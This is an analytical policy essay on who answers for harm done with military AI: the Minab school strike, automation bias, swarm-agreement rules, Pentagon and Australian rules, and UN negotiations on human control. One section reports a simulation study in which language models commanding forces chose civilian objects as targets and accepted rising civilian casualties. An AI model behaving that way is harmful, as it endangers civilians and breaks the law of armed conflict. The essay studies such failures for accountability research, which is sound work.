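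The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, belonging to Iran's most powerful military force. Commercial satellite images suggest that walls and separate entrances had divided it from the base by 2017, and a picture from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. The Los Angeles Times reports that an American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which kept listing the site as military. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials had used a seven-year-old image that did not show the school. That is hard to reconcile with the 2018 picture, and only the full investigation is likely to explain the discrepancy.

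Accounts of AI's part in the strike differ. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that, according to former military officials and others, analysts had missed small changes in satellite pictures and public information about the school, and AI would have been unlikely to make that error. In September, the officials who spoke about the Pentagon's investigation said some Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven and had expected it to flag stale intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

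These accounts are compatible. Some people let a database entry go out of date, and others did not check it because they thought the software would. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) is right that nothing published so far shows an AI system deciding by itself to attack a school. The site went into Maven with other candidates and came out as a recommended target for the first day, but no public source shows how much the software's ranking contributed to that. A slower process might not have caught the mistake either, since it had already gone uncorrected for years.

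After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and it has reportedly caught some already. That suggests software could have done the check that Central Command's staff mistakenly thought it was doing.

The last human decision was to approve the target and launch the missiles. Formally, that decision settled everything, including the building, the weapon and the hour. But the people who approved the strike judged that a Revolutionary Guard facility was worth attacking, and the building was a school. If Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, the people who launched the drones near Bakhmut left more to the software but better understood what they were choosing.

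Earlier decisions may have mattered more. The officials said that the Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming assault had left less time to finalise targets. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also dismantled most of the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm, cutting the staff of several by roughly 90%. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. No member of such a team reviewed the Minab site, although such reviews had become routine. It is unclear whether a review would have found the mistake. Still, a government that orders more strikes in less time with fewer checks accepts a higher risk of hitting the wrong building, even if nobody estimates that risk.

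The Pentagon has not published its findings, and news outlets had reported no release by early December. Its investigation began in March, and by September officials described it as nearly complete. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to Hegseth planned to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. A bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the report to a committee within 30 days of completing it, but the department could easily avoid that deadline by continuing to call the investigation unfinished.

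In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks at both Minab and the town of Lamerd, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The Lamerd strike, on the same day as the one at Minab, killed 22 people. The mission said that the failure to verify the school "went beyond negligence", which points towards recklessness, and recklessness can sometimes support a conviction. But the finding is not legally binding, and a trial at the International Criminal Court is unlikely because neither Iran nor the United States has joined it.

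### How readily people defer to a machine

The staff who expected Maven to catch errors were behaving much as people do in experiments. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed volunteers a quick series of images marked as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its mark, and the volunteer had to say which it was and whether to fire a missile at it. A robot then gave its opinion, after which the volunteer could change the answer. The robot's opinions were random, but when it disagreed, people reversed their decisions in most cases. Their accuracy fell to no better than chance, from about 70% before hearing from the robot to about 50% afterwards.

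The volunteers had some excuse, since they had seen each image only briefly and most people would assume that a robot in a laboratory knows something. But an officer reviewing a target often has a similarly uncertain memory of the evidence and a machine whose answer seems certain.

Learning about AI does not steadily reduce people's tendency to trust it too much. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to classify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then let them change their answers after advice from either a human analyst or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. The study predates today's models, and many more people have used AI since. If the pattern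 still holds, a short introductory course might make officers worse reviewers than no course.

The West Point cadets were warier of a mistaken chatbot than the public was, but professional training does not always protect people from wrong advice. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues in Pakistan, 44 doctors who had taken a course in using AI each diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73% on average, against about 85% for the rest, even though they had time to think and were in no danger.

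Soldiers made similar errors long before language models existed. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The British board of inquiry found that the system had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Part of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had to rely on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. They decided to fire, but almost everything they knew about the target came from the system.

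Ten days later another Patriot unit killed an American navy pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that the system was tracking a ballistic missile that did not exist. The last human decision was an officer's order to bring the launchers to readiness. The officer did not mean it as an order to shoot, but had not realised that the system was in automatic mode, and it fired.

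A task force of the Pentagon's Defense Science Board reported in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained crews to trust its software. It would therefore be unfair to treat that trust as a personal weakness. An army can train crews to doubt a system instead, but they also need something to check it against. The Tornado's crew could have told the battery who they were, but the battery had no direct way to ask them.

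### What the reviewer has to catch

The reviewer's importance also depends on what the machine proposes. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) put three language models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, in charge of forces in 90 simulated crises across three regions. All three chose some civilian objects as targets, which the law of armed conflict forbids. LLaMA chose an average of 3.47 per simulation and Gemini 0.90. A measure of the civilian casualties the models would accept also rose from 16.5 in the early turns of a crisis to 27.7 in the late ones.

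Newer models have replaced all three, so the scores are out of date. The three were also general-purpose models, without the rules and checks that an army would presumably add. The method is still useful because it lets a buyer compare models before anyone uses them. If a reviewer rejected two out of every three civilian targets, about 1.2 per simulation would still get through with LLaMA, but only 0.3 with Gemini. The official who picks the model may therefore protect more civilians than the officer who reviews its proposals, and should have to explain the choice.

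The rise in tolerance is a separate problem for reviewers. An officer who approves a list on the first morning may assume that the tenth list reflects the same tolerance, when the model's proposals have become more dangerous. A test that covers only the opening of a crisis would miss this change.

### When several drones have to agree

Armies could try to replace the human check with a mechanical one by making several machines agree before any of them attacks. A drone swarm needs some rule for this anyway, and the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026) describes three ways to organise a swarm. In a small team, the drones may engage only when each member's own threshold for a target is met. A large group may count an operation as a success if enough members reach their targets, whatever happens to the others. Or one drone may lead while the rest follow, which means an enemy can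 deceive the whole swarm by deceiving the leader.

Engineers and commanders set the rule long before the swarm flies. The article argues that lawyers should therefore examine the rule when they review a new weapon, and should be able to say where human judgement enters. That seems right, because the choice of rule greatly affects who gets hurt.

Take five drones looking at a farmer's tractor. Each has a 5% chance of mistaking it for a tank, and for now their errors are independent, so one drone's mistake makes another's no more likely. If any one drone can trigger an attack, the chance of a wrongful attack is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. If at least three must agree, it is

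10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%,

where the three terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five drones are wrong. If all five must agree, it is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million.

Requiring all five drones to agree would make the swarm miss most real tanks. If each drone recognises a tank 80% of the time, all five will do so only 33% of the time, while at least three will do so 94% of the time. A commander who is losing a battle may well relax the unanimity rule.

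More seriously, the drones' errors are probably not independent. Drones in a swarm usually run the same software, trained on the same pictures. If those pictures included no tractors with raised front loaders, every drone may mistake a raised loader for a gun. Agreement among five drones is then closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

If just one in five of each drone's false alarms comes from such a shared flaw, each drone still mistakes the tractor for a tank 5% of the time, but all five make that mistake together in 1% of cases.

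| Rule for attacking | Independent errors | One false alarm in five is shared | All false alarms are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one drone is enough | 22.6% | 19.4% | 5% |
| At least three must agree | 0.12% | 1.1% | 5% |
| All five must agree | 0.00003% | 1.0% | 5% |
| The others follow a leader | 5% | 5% | 5% |

When all the drones must agree before an attack, a modest shared flaw makes a wrongful attack about 32,000 times more likely, even though no individual drone is less accurate. A maker who reports only that each drone is wrong 5% of the time therefore tells the commander very little about the swarm's reliability. The useful test is to show all the drones the same difficult objects and count how often they fail together.

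An army can make errors more independent by mixing radar with cameras, or by using software that different companies trained on different data. An enemy will still look for something that fools every sensor at once. The Lieber Institute article describes an enemy who spends several weeks gradually corrupting a swarm's shared picture of its surroundings. The swarm's records would stay consistent, and an investigator who relied on them could conclude that the swarm's attack had been well founded.

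People also make shared errors. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in the Afghan mountains in August 2009. About twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in. The platoon's snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location, wounding two Rangers. The three sources had agreed, but the intercepts may have led everyone on the ridge to expect an enemy where they saw movement.

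Ramos thinks AI that flagged contradictions might have helped that day, but he opposes letting a machine make the decision. The story is weak evidence that people judge better than machines, since an experienced officer with several sources got it wrong. It is better evidence that a person can answer for a decision afterwards, because Ramos had known what he was deciding and told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his.

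### Blame for a decision somebody else designed

A person who approves a machine's choice without really judging it can still take the blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they shield the system and its builders from blame, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the passengers.

Devitt's *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2024) applies this to teams of soldiers and AI that harm civilians. Armies have always had some bad people who commit crimes and some people too ill to be responsible for their actions. Devitt adds a third group, good people whom an army "cooks" by putting them in situations where nobody could decide well. Some become detached from what they are doing, and others suffer moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something that violates their values. A drone operator who approves a strike on a machine's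 advice, and later sees pictures of the children it killed, may feel guilty whatever an inquiry concludes.

Devitt suggests treating such positions as a workplace hazard, which an employer must identify and reduce before anyone is hurt. She would also have investigators go back through each decision with operators and ask what they knew, what they could have changed and whether they felt responsible. Everyone involved might claim to have been cooked, but their answers can also count against them. An officer who had an hour, a recent photograph and the power to refuse a target, and used none of them, would not have that excuse.

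If the investigators of the Minab strike asked these questions, they might find that the last officer to approve the target had a few minutes to review a file that showed no sign of a school. Punishing only that officer would spare those who set the pace of approvals, left the database uncorrected and removed the people whose job was to look for schools.

At the bridge nobody could approve anything, but suppose the link had held. An officer at headquarters sees that the system plans to send four soldiers across open ground, at a risk of 4% each, and has one minute to object. The figure is under the cap. If the army had added three other copies of the software, they would probably also report 4%, because they were trained on the same data about open ground. Most officers would approve, and two soldiers would be about as likely to die as they were without an officer's approval.

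The officer might do better by estimating the danger before seeing the system's figure. An officer who had looked at the ground and estimated 15% or 20% would at least have noticed that the two figures disagreed and had a reason to ask for another route. Making that estimate takes more than a minute, and somebody has to decide before the battle whether the soldiers can wait.

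## Who may accept the risk, and do the rules keep that with a person?

Armies already have rules about who may decide to expose soldiers to danger. In the US Army, the greater the risk, the more senior the officer who has to accept it, and officials who buy weapons follow a similar rule for dangers in the equipment. Both rules depend on a person signing for the risk, so they work less well when nobody knows about a risk until a machine has already taken it.

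### How the US Army decides who may accept a danger

US Army leaders rate each hazard of a task by how probable and how severe the harm would be. The Army's risk-management manual combines the two ratings in a table, where "catastrophic" harm includes death.

| Severity | Frequent | Likely | Occasional | Seldom | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Extremely high | Extremely high | High | High | Medium |
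| Critical | Extremely high | High | High | Medium | Low |
| Moderate | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Negligible | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Low |

The leader then looks for ways to reduce the danger, such as a safer route or covering fire, and rates it again. The remaining risk determines who may accept it. In a common arrangement, a company commander (a captain) may accept low risk, a battalion commander (a lieutenant colonel) medium risk, and a brigade commander (a colonel) high risk, while extremely high risk must be accepted by a general. Senior commanders can set stricter limits for their own units. If a task turns out to be more dangerous than expected, its leader is supposed to refer the decision upwards.

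The method covers enemy fire as well as accidents, so it applies to the crossing at the bridge. The manual describes probability mainly in words, so officers must decide which word fits a given percentage. Suppose the commander is a colonel whose staff treat a 4% risk of death as occasional and a 20% risk as likely. The crossing was a high risk by the system's figure of 4%, which a colonel may accept, but an extremely high risk by the true figure of 20%, which only a general could have approved.

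A risk estimate therefore determines whose approval is needed. If software rates a danger too low, the decision stays with someone too junior to make it, who has no way of knowing that it should have gone to someone more senior.

The rating also depends on whether the staff measure the risk to each soldier or to the group. Each soldier's estimated risk was 4%, but the chance that at least one of the four would die was 1 − 0.96⁴, or about 15%. With the true risk, that chance was about 59%. Whoever sets up the software has to specify which figure it compares with the limit. Here it was the individual risk, because the commander's 5% cap applied to each soldier.

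### Who signs for software that could kill

The Pentagon uses a safety standard called MIL-STD-882E for dangers in the equipment itself. According to AcqNotes, a reference site on American defence purchasing, engineers applying the standard must also assess hazards from AI and autonomous weapons.

They again rate severity and probability, but a new program has no history to show how often it will fail. For software, the standard therefore requires engineers to assess how much control the program has and how bad a failure would be. The more control it has, the more checking it needs. The table gives the five levels of control, which the standard calls software control categories, and the checks required when a failure could kill.

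| Category | What the software does | Required checks if failure could kill |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Controls dangerous equipment, with no chance for anyone or anything to step in safely | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety tests |
| Semi-autonomous | Controls dangerous equipment, with time for a safe intervention | The same |
| Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that something or someone else must complete, with independent backups | The same, without the analysis of code |
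| Influential | Gives safety-related information to an operator who decides | Analysis of requirements and architecture, plus in-depth safety tests |
| No safety impact | Neither controls dangerous equipment nor informs decisions about safety | None |

It makes sense to check advice less thoroughly than commands, as long as the operator really decides. But if soldiers nearly always follow the advice, as Sparrow and Henschke expect, the software controls what happens almost as much as if it gave orders. Engineers should therefore classify a program by how people use it in practice, which they can learn only by watching soldiers work with it.

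A driverless supply truck may operate in a depot where soldiers walk about. If its software fails to recognise a person, the truck may kill someone before anyone can stop it. Because the function is autonomous and the possible harm is catastrophic, the software needs the fullest set of checks. The engineers' findings then determine who must accept the remaining risk.

| Result of the checks | Risk level | Who accepts it |
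|---|---|---|
| The programme leaves some of the required checks undone | High | The service's top purchasing official |
| A 1 in 2,000 chance of a death over a truck's life | Serious | The executive in charge of a group of programmes |
| Less than a 1 in 1,000,000 chance over a truck's life | Medium | The manager of the truck programme |

For serious and high risks, a representative of the units that will use the truck must also formally agree, so the programme manager can't skip the checks and approve the result alone. But a risk that looks small for one truck may not be small for a whole fleet. If the army buys 1,000 trucks, each with an independent 1 in 2,000 chance of killing someone, the chance of at least one death is 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 39%. Engineers following the standard consider the whole fleet for this reason.

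The same method could apply to the battle manager if its engineers listed "underestimates the danger of open ground" as a hazard. An official would then have had to accept that the system would sometimes make this mistake before any unit received it. The deaths at the bridge involved two risks: that the system would misjudge the ground, and that this crossing would kill someone. An official who buys equipment can accept the first, but only a commander can accept the second, and the commander must know about the first to judge the second properly. An army should therefore give commanders the list of accepted hazards with the system, in words they can use, instead of leaving it in the programme's files.

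### What the Pentagon's weapons directive requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It counts a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, the weapon can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator, even when an operator can override it. A weapon that attacks only targets an operator has selected is semi-autonomous. The operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but naming a model of tank is not enough. Wood's anti-tank weapon, which hunts any armoured vehicle in an area, would therefore count as autonomous.

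Under the directive, designers must ensure that a weapon's commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to its use of force. The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 text, told reporters that it did not prohibit developing any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023).

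The directive relies mainly on senior review. Three top officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before any unit receives it. The Pentagon's policy chief and the second-highest military officer take part both times, joined first by the head of research and later by the head of purchasing. They check that the weapon can complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intends, that it stops or asks an operator if it can't, and that its design takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets. If the makers substantially change the algorithms or the mission, the weapon needs a new review. This partly answers the worry about models that change after testing, though somebody has to judge which changes are substantial.

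The directive's public text sets no numerical limit on how often a weapon may attack the wrong target. Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, and the head of research oversees the setting of minimum thresholds. The reviewers therefore accept risk when they approve a weapon, but outsiders cannot tell how much.

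Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the review, as are weapons that use only non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment. Weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming missiles and drones are also exempt if an operator supervises them. If there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review for any other weapon.

The directive also excludes cyber operations, mines, unarmed vehicles and any system that is not a weapon. The last exclusion matters most for the bridge case. In version B the battle manager chose a target and attacked it, so the directive would apply if the software and its drones together count as a weapon system, as they would under the wider definition that CSIS proposes. But a battle manager that only directed soldiers' movements would probably fall outside the directive.

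Even if the directive covered the crossing, its reviewers would be looking for a different kind of failure. They try to prevent "unintended engagements", in which American force hits people or objects that commanders did not mean to attack. That does not include the death of a soldier whom software sent into enemy fire. The directive therefore protects the two civilians better than the four soldiers. An essay from INSS, a research institute of the US National Defense University, calls the directive's scope insufficient now that AI can work across command and control as well as in weapons. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the definitions instead of replacing them. An update could fix this problem if it covered software that directs people.

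### What changed in American policy in 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine (its official guidance on choosing what to attack) but didn't announce it. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the doctrine says humans currently initiate actions, and it anticipates systems in which AI initiates them while humans monitor. It adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns against relying too heavily on AI and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply any. Commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their area.

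The passage about autonomous systems is in a chapter on the future, so it doesn't authorise anyone to use them now. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Still, the doctrine changes what planners prepare for. A person who monitors an attack instead of initiating it doesn't decide whether to make it, only whether to interfere, and may never make that decision.

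The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. The update must ensure that the AI systems the Pentagon adopts "respect the chain of command", which the memorandum defines as a properly designated succession of individuals. Under this definition, a program cannot be part of the chain because it is not an individual. But a commander could still let a program choose who crosses a bridge, as long as the authority officially stays with the commander.

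The memorandum also requires AI systems to be controllable, which could prove more restrictive. By its definition, people must be able to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Once the jamming began, nobody could monitor or correct the battle manager. A strict reading would bar any system that keeps giving orders after losing contact, though the Pentagon could argue that the battle manager was controllable by design and that the enemy interfered.

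The memorandum also has an "Accountability" section, which keeps commanders and agency heads responsible. The obligations listed there concern censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and civil liberties. The section does not say who answers for a death on the battlefield.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. That week, the Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump's AI mandate* called for building human control into the systems themselves. *Law at the Speed of AI*, published in November, reported no public evidence on whether the Pentagon had updated the directive. The 2023 text therefore remains the best guide to the rules.

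The Pentagon has meanwhile begun reorganising the people who buy and use these systems. *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that on 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, which would join eleven existing combatant commands. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes an internal memo of 30 November that sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating the commander and 1 October 2027 for an initial working capability. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, the defence secretary could delegate existing powers if no law passes.

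The new command could affect who accepts risk, because Hegseth wants it to have powers like those of the Army or Navy. Under MIL-STD-882E, the buyers accept a serious risk, and the users' representative has to agree. If one command both bought drones and represented the units that use them, both decisions might come from the same headquarters, under a general whose job is to field drones quickly. Congress could prevent this by requiring the users' representative to come from another command.

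Hegseth has also changed what happens when an official refuses. A memo he signed on 28 September about counter-drone weapons, summarised in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, requires commanders to weigh the danger of delay alongside the danger of using the weapon. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation, and the services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk.

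This is a reasonable response, since soldiers without a defence may die while officials check it. The signed refusal also identifies who made a decision that would otherwise be hard to trace. But having to sign a refusal gives an official who has doubts a reason to approve the weapon. An army that wants honest reviews should require approvers to record which risks they accepted and why, so that approving a weapon is at least as much work as refusing it.

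### Australia's named officer and authority that narrows

Australia's rule that a named Accountable Officer answers for each AI function makes it easier to identify who is responsible than the American directive does. *Law at the Speed of AI* explains that the armed forces must document every delegation of authority and every transfer of accountability between these officers. An inquiry should then be able to find out who held the post when the system launched a strike. Under the American directive, the inquiry would have to work out how responsibility divides among the reviewers, the commander who used the weapon and the person who operated it.

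But the Australian rule guarantees only that somebody is accountable. The Accountable Officer chooses how people control the system, and may decide that individual actions need no human approval. The rule also relies on paperwork, which cannot stop a machine from exceeding its documented authority.

*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes to enforce the limits with digital credentials. A register would name each system's Accountable Officer and set out what the system may do. Whenever authority is passed down, the recipient would get a credential that cannot permit more than the one above it. Suppose the Accountable Officer authorises surveillance and strikes across a valley for twelve hours. A colonel might pass the battle manager authority over the east bank for six hours, and the battle manager could give a drone a credential for surveillance of a single road, which would not allow it to launch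 a strike. If the colonel revoked the battle manager's credential, the drone's would lapse too.

To show how this would work without a radio link, the paper describes a hypothetical search-and-rescue drone in the mountains. The drone receives its mission limits before launch, and a dedicated chip checks each manoeuvre against them and blocks any that fall outside. The drone's authority ends when it reaches the edge of its area or its permitted time runs out. An order to stop takes effect only once contact returns.

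This would clearly improve on a written order, because the limits would bind the machine even when nobody was watching, and each decision would leave a record. The proposal still lacks real-world testing, and the paper defers lethal autonomous weapons to a later one. A chip can check that a drone has stayed inside a valley, but a credential with the commander's 5% cap would still have relied on the system's own risk estimate and permitted the crossing.

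### Whether the law should guarantee a human some time

Directive 3000.09 is a policy that the Pentagon can waive, and a president can order the Pentagon to rewrite it. ARI, an American group that campaigns for AI regulation, wants Congress to set a minimum requirement that officials could not change on their own. Under its proposal, a person would have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous system used lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but would have to notify Congress. Defences that must react immediately, such as those against incoming missiles, would be exempt.

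ARI bases the five-second figure on research suggesting that people need about three seconds to form a minimal understanding of a situation and keep learning quickly until about seven. One of the two studies it cites tested drivers taking over from automated cars. A driver can look at the road, but an officer may have to find out whether a building is a school, which nobody can do in five seconds. ARI also says that when an attack unfolds in ten seconds or less, it hardly matters whether the weapon is in manual or automatic mode, because the operator can't process its recommendations. By that reasoning five seconds is too short, and ARI presents it as a bare minimum that is useful only with good training and clear displays.

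One military objection to a legal minimum is speed. An operator who takes five seconds over each of 60 targets needs five minutes, during which a faster enemy can keep shooting. The exemption for urgent defence answers part of this objection, but it doesn't cover drones hunting one another over a battlefield. Autonomy can also keep soldiers out of danger. A platform that must wait for permission becomes useless when the enemy jams its link, and ARI accepts this as the strongest argument for autonomy. But it replies that mistakes are also most dangerous when contact is lost, because no person can catch them.

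Both points are right, and no fixed number of seconds settles the dispute. The waiver is the more useful part of the proposal. A commander would have to make a deliberate exception to send a system into heavy jamming with permission to strike, and Congress would learn of it. If commanders issued waivers routinely, the rule would protect nobody during an attack, but an inquiry could at least establish who had given up the human decision. The law would need to require a reason and an expiry date for each waiver.

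ARI's other proposal addresses problems that no operator can fix in a few seconds. Before the Pentagon signed a contract, the maker would have to document the system's training data, where the system is likely to fail and which uses would be inappropriate. ARI's example is Maven, whose image recognition was trained mainly on pictures from the Middle East and worked poorly in Ukraine until engineers added local images. A similar document for the battle manager might have shown that nobody had tested its estimates on open ground under fire. Secrecy is a weaker objection here, because the military could see the document without publishing it.

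### Decisions the system makes after someone has signed

Under each of these rules, a person accepts the risk at some point before the battle. The rules differ in what happens when the system later encounters a danger nobody considered.

| Rule or proposal | What a person accepts beforehand | What happens when a new danger appears |
|---|---|---|
| US Army risk management | The remaining risk of a planned task | The leader on the spot reassesses it and refers it upwards if necessary |
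| MIL-STD-882E | The known hazards of the equipment | Engineers reassess the system after finding a new hazard |
| Directive 3000.09 | The weapon's design and intended use | The weapon must stop or ask if it cannot keep to its operator's intentions |
| Australian policy | The decisions to deploy and use the system | The Accountable Officer still answers, but may not have decided |
| Digital credentials | The limits of the mission | The machine refuses actions outside those limits |
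| ARI's legal minimum | Any waiver | Without a waiver, a person has five seconds to object to lethal force |

Only the Army's method has someone judge the new danger as a whole, and it assumes that the leader on the spot is human. The automatic safeguards work when the system can detect that it has reached a limit. At the bridge it could not detect this, so the safeguards would not have made it stop or ask a person, even if the link had worked.

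ARI's rule would have made the strike in version B unlawful without a waiver, because the jammed system could not have given anyone five seconds to object. The rule would not have affected the crossing, because sending soldiers across a field is not a use of lethal force.

An army could protect the soldiers by giving the system less authority than its commander has. Suppose the colonel may accept high risks but lets the battle manager order only medium ones while the link is down. In the Army's table, a danger that could kill is medium only if death is unlikely. The system had rated a death at the crossing as occasional, so it would have left the decision to the senior soldier present. The lower limit would also allow for some bad estimates. If the system rated a death as unlikely when it was really occasional, two steps higher, the true risk would still be high, which the colonel may accept.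 An error of three steps would put the risk above what the colonel may accept.

Most moves under fire carry a risk of death above "unlikely", so a system under this order could seldom move anyone, and the army would lose much of the speed it bought the system for. Soldiers might also be in more danger if they stayed where they were. The colonel would have to weigh both drawbacks before the battle, using test results that show how often the system's ratings are wrong and by how many steps.

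## What states have agreed about human responsibility

Directive 3000.09 binds only the Pentagon, and Australia's rules bind only Australia. For more than a decade, governments have discussed common rules in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. They agree that humans must stay responsible for what autonomous weapons do, but have not agreed on which humans or what a government must do about it.

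### The guiding principles of 2019

A group of governmental experts has led the work since 2017 and agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, quote one of them: "Human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained". The stated reason is that accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". Under another principle, states should ensure accountability partly by operating such weapons within a responsible chain of human command and control.

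Nearly everyone who writes about responsibility gaps could accept the principle on human responsibility. Sparrow agrees that a machine cannot be accountable, and concludes that sometimes nobody is. Wood agrees too, but would hold the person who deployed the weapon responsible. The principle rules out blaming the machine but does not settle who is responsible instead. The principle on the chain of command goes further and supports holding the commander responsible, because an army has a particular officer at each level.

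Neither principle is legally binding, but governments use both in argument. The United States helped draft them and has cited them since, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). An army could satisfy both principles by naming a commander in the system's paperwork, because neither requires that the commander still be able to reach the system when it makes a decision.

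### From "meaningful human control" to "control and human judgment"

Many governments therefore wanted a rule about control as well. Its wording changed several times.

| Date | Wording | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | "Meaningful human control" | A draft protocol from 14 states |
| November 2024 | A ban on weapons that operate without "context-appropriate" human control and judgement | The experts' working draft |
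| December 2025 | A statement that context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed | The experts' working draft |
| March 2026 | "Good faith human judgement and care" | An American proposal |
| September 2026 | "Control and human judgment" | The experts' final report |

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes the 2024 ban. The group's own *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025) contains the milder statement.

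Critics of the term "meaningful human control" thought it implied that a person must keep making decisions while the weapon operates. They argued that the human involvement the law requires depends on the situation. The group's chair offered "context-appropriate" as a compromise, and Bruun and colleagues report that most states accepted it in 2025.

States still disagreed about whether the law already requires such control. Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) thought it did, at least implicitly. The United States considered control and judgement useful guidance on how to comply with the law. The difference would matter in an inquiry. If the law requires control, a state that uses a weapon nobody can control has broken the law, whatever the weapon hits. If control is only a means of complying, the state breaks the law only when an attack is itself unlawful,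 and an attack based on a reasonable mistake is often lawful.

The dispute was also about who answers. In a September debate transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Panama's delegate argued that human control is needed to determine who is legally responsible when an autonomous weapon's operation leads to a war crime. This resembles Matthias's claim that blame requires control. According to the Lieber Institute article, the American view is that too much emphasis on controlling machines can obscure the accountability of commanders and operators. That view works for requiring officers to explain themselves and for disciplining them, but less well for criminal punishment, which depends on what the officer knew and did.

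In the same debate, delegates discussed a proposal to change "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". Israel welcomed the change because the old phrase could suggest continuous supervision. Pakistan objected that the new word order could imply that a machine may control itself.

Pakistan's delegate also distinguished a duty of care from a duty of capacity. A commander can meet a duty of care by acting diligently, whatever the system can do. A duty of capacity requires that someone can still act on a human judgement. Norway proposed wording of this second kind, which would require people to be able to apply a new judgement when circumstances change. Singapore thought a similar Irish proposal would be impossible to meet in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Norway replied that such wording did not require constant control. If the law requires a new judgement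 at some point, someone must be able to apply it then.

Norway's reply is convincing for a system that shoots down a missile, since little about nearby civilians is likely to change in the few seconds that takes. But a battle manager may hold a bridge for hours, and civilians can arrive at any time. Under a duty of capacity, the army could not have let it launch strikes after losing contact unless somebody at the bridge could stop it. The commander might have met a duty of care by setting sensible limits beforehand, including one for civilians.

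The Red Cross's position was closer to Wood's than its support for a treaty might suggest. Its delegate said that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly.

### What the experts adopted in September 2026

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September. Their chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, presented it the following week at a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report's elements include a description of the weapons, a requirement for control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk, and measures on responsibility and accountability.

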